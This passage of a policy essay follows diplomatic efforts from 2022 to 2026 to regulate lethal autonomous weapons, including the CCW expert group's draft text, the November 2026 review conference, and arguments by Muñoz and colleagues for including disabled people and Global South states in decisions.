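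Russia has therefore based its opposition on other grounds. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and expected these weapons to bring large advantages, including for compliance with humanitarian law, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This is a claim about whether the weapons are good for civilians, and waiting for more data would not necessarily change Russia's position.

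### Latin America and the Belén Communiqué

In their paper for SEHLAC, Muñoz and Díaz had asked the region's governments for a treaty, and some were already sympathetic. In 2021 Costa Rica, Panama, Peru and Uruguay joined the Philippines and Sierra Leone in a working paper for the Geneva talks. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues cite it as one of the few efforts to consider how the weapons would affect marginalised groups.

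In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a two-day conference near San José for governments, international organisations and civil society. Stop Killer Robots held its own international meeting beforehand. The conference ended on 24 February with the Belén Communiqué, in which 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called for "the urgent negotiation of a legally binding international instrument" containing prohibitions and regulations, as quoted in The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation*.

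The Communiqué commits its signatories to work together for a negotiation, but largely leaves the treaty's contents to that negotiation. In *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, Moyes (2023) acknowledges that it sets no specific roadmap. Moyes has coordinated work for Stop Killer Robots and is hardly neutral, but he identifies two practical gains: the Communiqué made it normal for governments to work on the subject outside the CCW, and it brought in Caribbean states that are not represented there.

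SEHLAC's contribution is hard to isolate because the Costa Rican government, the Red Cross and the wider coalition were all working toward the same goal. Several governments in the region kept up the effort. Brazil read a joint statement for 42 countries in Geneva in September 2025, and Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the seven states that formally proposed negotiations in November 2026.

Muñoz's A+ Alliance profile records that she has also spoken on official panels, including one for the UN Security Council, but does not include what she argued. Her demands on governments are clearer in the 2022 article, which ends with a call for a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control through prohibitions and regulations, and for a process that includes people with disabilities and other marginalised groups.

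### Counting support

The UN General Assembly is another alternative to the CCW because it includes every UN member and can decide by majority vote. In May 2025 it held informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, where states outside the CCW could take part. But the Assembly's resolutions have mostly encouraged the CCW talks in Geneva instead of replacing them.

Campaigners publish frequent tallies of supportive governments. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the coalition's monitoring project, tracks support for the Geneva draft, as does Human Rights Watch (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count from the middle of the November 2026 conference. The numbers are easy to confuse because the governments were agreeing to different things:

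| Date | States | What they supported | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2022 | 83 | A legally binding instrument | Díaz Figueroa and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | 161 | A General Assembly resolution urging the Geneva group to finish its work soon | Stop Killer Robots |
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiations within the CCW, based on the draft text | Automated Decision Research |
| September 2026 | 76 | Moving to negotiations | Human Rights Watch |
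| November 2026 | 98 | A legally binding instrument | Stop Killer Robots |

The 161 votes are a poor measure of support for a treaty, because a government can vote for faster talks while hoping they fail. The increase from 83 to 98 states over four years is the fairest comparison. In that time, the weapons moved from prototypes to use on the battlefield.

### The text of September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on its rolling text and adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised it for the preparatory meeting. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system and affirms that humanitarian law applies. It requires control and human judgment, calls for measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and covers responsibility and accountability. It also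 requires that users be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in the circumstances of its use.

None of this is binding. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the paragraphs could end up in either a treaty or a voluntary code.

Three days before the adoption, Human Rights Watch had praised the draft's treatment of human control. The draft included limits on the type of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks. Only a human could change the targets or the mission, and someone would have to be able to switch the weapon off. The draft also referred to preventing and mitigating bias, which is probably the closest the talks have come to Muñoz's argument, although several governments and organisations had raised the same concern.

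The final text was weaker than many had wanted. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In den Bosch's summary of the result mentions risk reduction but does not single out bias. Human Rights Watch had also asked for the word "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control", but in his summary it applies only to "judgment". Russia argued that each state should decide what form control takes. If that view prevailed, a government could comply with the rule by calling a hurried click on a list of targets "control".

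### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that they begin negotiating rules to keep machines from killing without human control. Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR. States had also obstructed earlier meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure and blocking observers from taking part, according to Reaching Critical Will, a feminist disarmament group that follows the talks. Blocking observers also excludes the survivors' organisations that Muñoz wants included.

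The delegates reached a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. They will spend two years drawing up an instrument, due by 2028, but have not decided whether it will be binding. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument", in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. Both descriptions are fair. The 2021 mandate also used the word "elaborate", but it referred only to "possible measures", and the group now has an agreed text to start from. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters that the outcome was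 "disappointing but could have been much worse".

### What Muñoz asked for and what states agreed

The biggest gap is legal force. Muñoz and her co-authors want a treaty, and the CCW has left that possibility open without promising it.

Human Rights Watch wanted a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people and regretted that the September draft had none, though it was willing to leave the matter to later negotiations. The 2022 article closes by calling for meaningful human control and does not demand a separate ban on targeting people, but its argument about bias gives a strong reason for one. Docherty points out that people could deliberately design a target profile to discriminate, for instance by using skin colour, or beards as a sign of young men of military age. Better training data would not prevent this. A rule requiring human control might, but only if the person in control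 objected to the profile.

Even the wording that Human Rights Watch welcomed would have had limited effect on bias. An army could test its software, reduce the difference between groups and declare the bias mitigated, even if the weapon still made more mistakes about wheelchair users than about anyone else. Muñoz and her co-authors say that improving data sets is not enough.

A CCW instrument would also not cover police use of autonomous weapons, because the convention governs armed conflict. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues consider police use equally worrying and expect military weapons to reach police forces. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could cover both war and policing.

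In den Bosch's summary omits victim assistance, the part of the cluster munition treaty on which Muñoz worked. Victim assistance would be awkward to transfer to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Someone injured by a drone in Yemen or Ukraine may never learn whether a person or a program selected them as a target, so a duty to assist only the victims of autonomous weapons would be almost impossible to apply. In 2007, Muñoz and Batson proposed a rule against favouring one weapon's survivors, which would suggest helping everyone injured in the conflict.

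The choice of forum is open again. Reuters reported that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to start a process outside the CCW, as Muñoz and her co-authors had urged four years earlier. Such a process could have enough support, since the 98 states calling for a treaty outnumber the 94 that signed the cluster munition treaty when it opened for signature in 2008. But signing a treaty that Russia and the United States have rejected is harder than calling for one, and the 42 countries Brazil spoke for in 2025 had asked specifically for negotiations within the CCW.

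## Who takes part in decisions: disability groups, the Global South and the Global Partnership on AI

If states move to another forum, they will also have to decide who may speak there. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues argue that the people most at risk from a use of AI have a right to help decide whether that use is acceptable, and that adding them to the data is not enough. An arms company could film a thousand wheelchair users and train a weapon to recognise them. The weapon might then make fewer mistakes, but the people filmed would still have had no say in whether it should exist.

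### The right to be consulted

Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires governments that have joined the convention to consult disabled people closely and involve them actively in decisions on issues relating to them, particularly through the organisations that represent them. A defence ministry might argue that this duty does not cover rules on drones, because those rules concern everyone equally.

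Weapons disable people as well as kill them, and war makes life harder for those who already had a disability. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues cite a Handicap International survey on humanitarian crises, in which 54% of disabled respondents reported a direct physical impact, sometimes including a new impairment. Three quarters said they lacked adequate access to basics such as water, shelter, food and health care.

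The duty has other limits. It binds governments individually, so one that consulted disabled people at home could arguably comply without bringing any of them to the talks in Geneva. The United States, a leading opponent of binding rules on autonomous weapons, has signed the disability convention but never ratified it. Article 4(3) also doesn't give anyone a veto, so a ministry could buy a weapon even if it had consulted every disability organisation in the country and all of them opposed the purchase.

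### Who has spoken in Geneva

According to the 2022 article, no organisation of disabled people had made a statement at the CCW since at least 2019. The four writers also found no evidence that governments had included such organisations in national consultations, and they say most states leave disabled people out of their delegations. They do not explain how they searched, but campaigners who follow the talks closely would probably have noticed an exception.

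The finding covers only representative organisations, so it excludes any disabled person who spoke for a government or a general campaign group. It also extends only to September 2022, before the 30 days of meetings that produced the rolling text, so the situation may have changed since.

The writers argue that disabled people and survivors of conflict have a right to take part in decisions about autonomous weapons, even though the weapons have no known victims. They also do not want states to wait for hundreds or thousands of casualties.

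This is a good answer as far as the right is concerned. A town considering a chemical plant consults the neighbours before anyone has been harmed. It is less obvious whom a government should invite to discuss drones, because a drone can go almost anywhere. Survivors of other weapons are a reasonable choice because they know what happens to an injured person in the ten years after an explosion, even if they know no more than anyone else about how software selects a target.

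The article is a small example of the participation its authors want. Díaz Figueroa has a disability, Henao Orozco is blind and Martínez is a landmine survivor. They and Muñoz paid for the work themselves, with a contribution from Stop Killer Robots.

### Countries that expect to be attacked

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues make a similar argument about states. They expect marginalised people in the Global South (the poorer countries of Latin America, Africa and Asia) to be among the first to suffer from autonomous weapons. They say it is easy, and even "self-serving", for a government to dismiss new rules as unnecessary when it knows that armies will probably test and use the weapons elsewhere.

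This explains some governments' positions better than others. Of the states the article lists as calling a treaty premature, Australia, Britain and the United States could feel fairly safe in 2022, but South Korea, which borders North Korea, could not. Ukraine has since used AI-powered drones against Russian soldiers, and Russia still opposes a treaty. A government that fears attack may want these weapons for its own defence rather than favour a ban.

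The argument fits Latin America and the Caribbean better. Few of the 33 states that signed the Belén Communiqué are likely to build advanced autonomous weapons, but all of them could one day face weapons built by others. The CCW works by consensus, so the signatories that belong to it formally have as much power there as the United States. But consensus only gives each state the power to block proposals, which is most useful to governments that want to keep the current law.

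### Inclusion within the campaign

Stop Killer Robots applied the same criticism to itself in 2020, when its steering committee set up a Working Group on Intersectionality. According to SGI's *Taking an Intersectional Approach to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), the committee invited three founding members because of their earlier work on the subject: Muñoz, for SEHLAC; Hayley Ramsay-Jones of SGI, a Buddhist organisation; and Thompson Chengeta of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

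The group first met officially that August. Its job was to make the campaign more diverse and help it take an intersectional approach. However, it could only make recommendations to the steering committee, much as an organisation consulted by a government can only advise. SGI published its account a month after the first meeting, too early to show whether the campaign changed.

### Muñoz and the Global Partnership on AI

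In the same year, Mexico nominated Muñoz to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). She served as an independent expert in its working group on responsible AI until 2022. The other three groups covered data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

She seems to have contributed mainly to a project on gender equality and diversity in AI. According to her A+ Alliance profile, she led its design. However, CEIMIA's *Towards real diversity and gender equality in artificial intelligence*, the project's web page, lists her as a member of the advisory group. It names the researcher Paola Ricaurte as co-lead and Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, as external lead.

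These accounts are compatible, since one person can design a project and others run it, and Muñoz's term ended two years before the results came out. In *Policy Guide for Implementing Transformative AI Policy Recommendations*, Hellegren Létourneau lists Muñoz first among the project's initial proposers, which is consistent with the profile's claim but doesn't quite confirm it. Hellegren Létourneau also names Ricaurte and Prud'homme as co-leads and thanks Muñoz for taking part in the working sessions that shaped the guide.

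Mila and CEIMIA launched the guide and the main report, *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 26 November 2024. Research ICT Africa's *Mila, CEIMIA and GPAI launch report and policy guide on gender equality* (2024) describes the report as the most comprehensive to date on its subject, though Research ICT Africa helped run the consultations behind it.

Those consultations involved more than 200 people from over 50 countries, according to *AI for everyone?*, a summary on the OECD's AI website. An average of about four people per country is enough to collect experiences and proposals, but too few to establish what women or disabled people in any one country want. Organisations of disabled people did contribute, which they had not done at the weapons talks up to 2022. Hellegren Létourneau thanks representatives of the International Disability Alliance and of Guatemala's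 national association of blind people.

### Substantive equality in practice

Formal equality means applying the same rule to everyone. Substantive equality also requires that people can use the rights the rule gives them. Suppose a Mexican city invites all its residents to a public hearing on face-recognition cameras. If the hearing is upstairs in a building without a lift, and in spoken Spanish only, a wheelchair user, a deaf person and someone who speaks only an indigenous language are invited like everyone else but cannot take part.

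Much of the policy guide is about removing such obstacles. Hellegren Létourneau advises governments to pay participants for their time and expertise, send them easy-to-read material beforehand, and budget for sign language interpreters, guide interpreters for deaf-blind people and interpreters for Indigenous languages. This mundane advice may be the most useful in the guide, because a survivors' association may be unable to afford the flight to Geneva, while a foreign ministry pays its diplomats to spend two weeks there.

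The guide also recommends compulsory assessments of an AI system's effects on human rights, and laws that give the public a right to take part before a decision is made ("ex ante"). A group that learns about the cameras after the city has signed the contract can do little more than ask for adjustments.

Another recommendation is to ease the burden of proof for people who bring discrimination claims. When software denies someone a benefit, that person usually cannot inspect the software, so it is hard for them to prove why they were refused. One solution would be to require the agency to show that its software was fair once the claimant has produced some evidence of discrimination.

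The guide recommends allowing organisations to process "special categories" of data, a legal term for sensitive information such as health and ethnic origin. Auditors cannot measure whether software fails disabled people unless they know who is disabled. But police or soldiers could use the same records to find those people. The guide also recommends protecting collective data rights, which might reduce the danger if the army respected them.

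Governments have not formally approved any of this. According to a notice in the guide, the project began before GPAI joined the OECD in mid-2024, members of the two bodies did not have to approve the result, and it should not count as their position. The guide is written mainly for civilian government. The intended readers it lists are leaders of national AI strategies, officials responsible for justice and human rights, and regulators, but not defence ministries.

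### Proposals for Mexico

The Mexican policy paper that Muñoz co-wrote in 2024 covers defence. Its nine authors were Mexican experts from GPAI and Mexican members of the Feminist AI Research Network, to which Muñoz belongs. *AI for everyone?* describes the network as nearly 100 academics, activists and practitioners who produce data, algorithms, models and policy proposals. Ricaurte and colleagues wrote in a personal capacity and addressed the paper especially to Mexico's incoming president.

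They want the groups most likely to be harmed to take part in decisions throughout the life of an AI system. Their counterexample is the northern state of Coahuila, which introduced biometric surveillance in 2021 and first used it during a women's protest against femicide. The state gave the contract to a foreign company that had already made serious privacy errors in other countries, and did not explain why this was the best use of public money.

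Ricaurte and colleagues also criticise proposals for Mexican policing systems that would analyse, among other things, how people walk. Such analysis could disadvantage people with prosthetic legs. The paper recommends banning mass biometric surveillance and predictive policing, and holding public deliberations before lawmakers allow other police uses of AI.

On weapons, the authors praise Mexico's diplomats for raising bias based on gender and skin colour, and ask them to add disability. They want any national AI law to cover the armed forces, including software that recommends targets to a human commander. They also want Mexico to push for negotiations in the UN General Assembly. Mexico has also continued to work through the CCW.

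One of the paper's smaller recommendations is that Mexico choose its nominees to international bodies openly and by clear criteria. This matters because whoever chooses the participants in a consultation can influence its conclusions. Several of the authors were in a good position to see the problem, since governments had nominated them to GPAI.

### Whether wider consultation changes decisions

In *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*, Moyo (2025) describes basing a session at the African School on Internet Governance on the GPAI report and asking participants how they could apply its ideas in their own countries. This shows that the report has reached people who may influence policy, but not that any government has changed a law because of it.

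The cluster munition treaty is still the best evidence that participation can change a decision, because survivors asked for an article on victim assistance and the treaty includes one. But the governments in those talks already wanted a ban and had chosen a forum without a veto, so they were receptive to the survivors. The CCW decides by consensus, so one of its 128 members could block a disability organisation's proposal even if the other 127 supported it.

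Consultation may produce answers Muñoz would not like. An association of disabled Ukrainian veterans might well support autonomous weapons that kept other soldiers out of the trenches, and its members would have the same right to be heard as Martínez. A ministry could also hold a meeting, change nothing and then claim disabled people had helped make the decision. Paying people and involving them early, as the policy guide recommends, would make this harder but not impossible.

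These difficulties do not undermine the claim that disabled people have a right to take part, because that right does not depend on whether they change the result. The claim that their participation would improve the rules does need evidence, and the two years of drafting that the CCW has just agreed to could supply some. Governments could pay for several disability organisations to attend, and could send them each draft in an accessible format. It would then be fairly easy to see which of their proposals reached the text and which states objected to the others.
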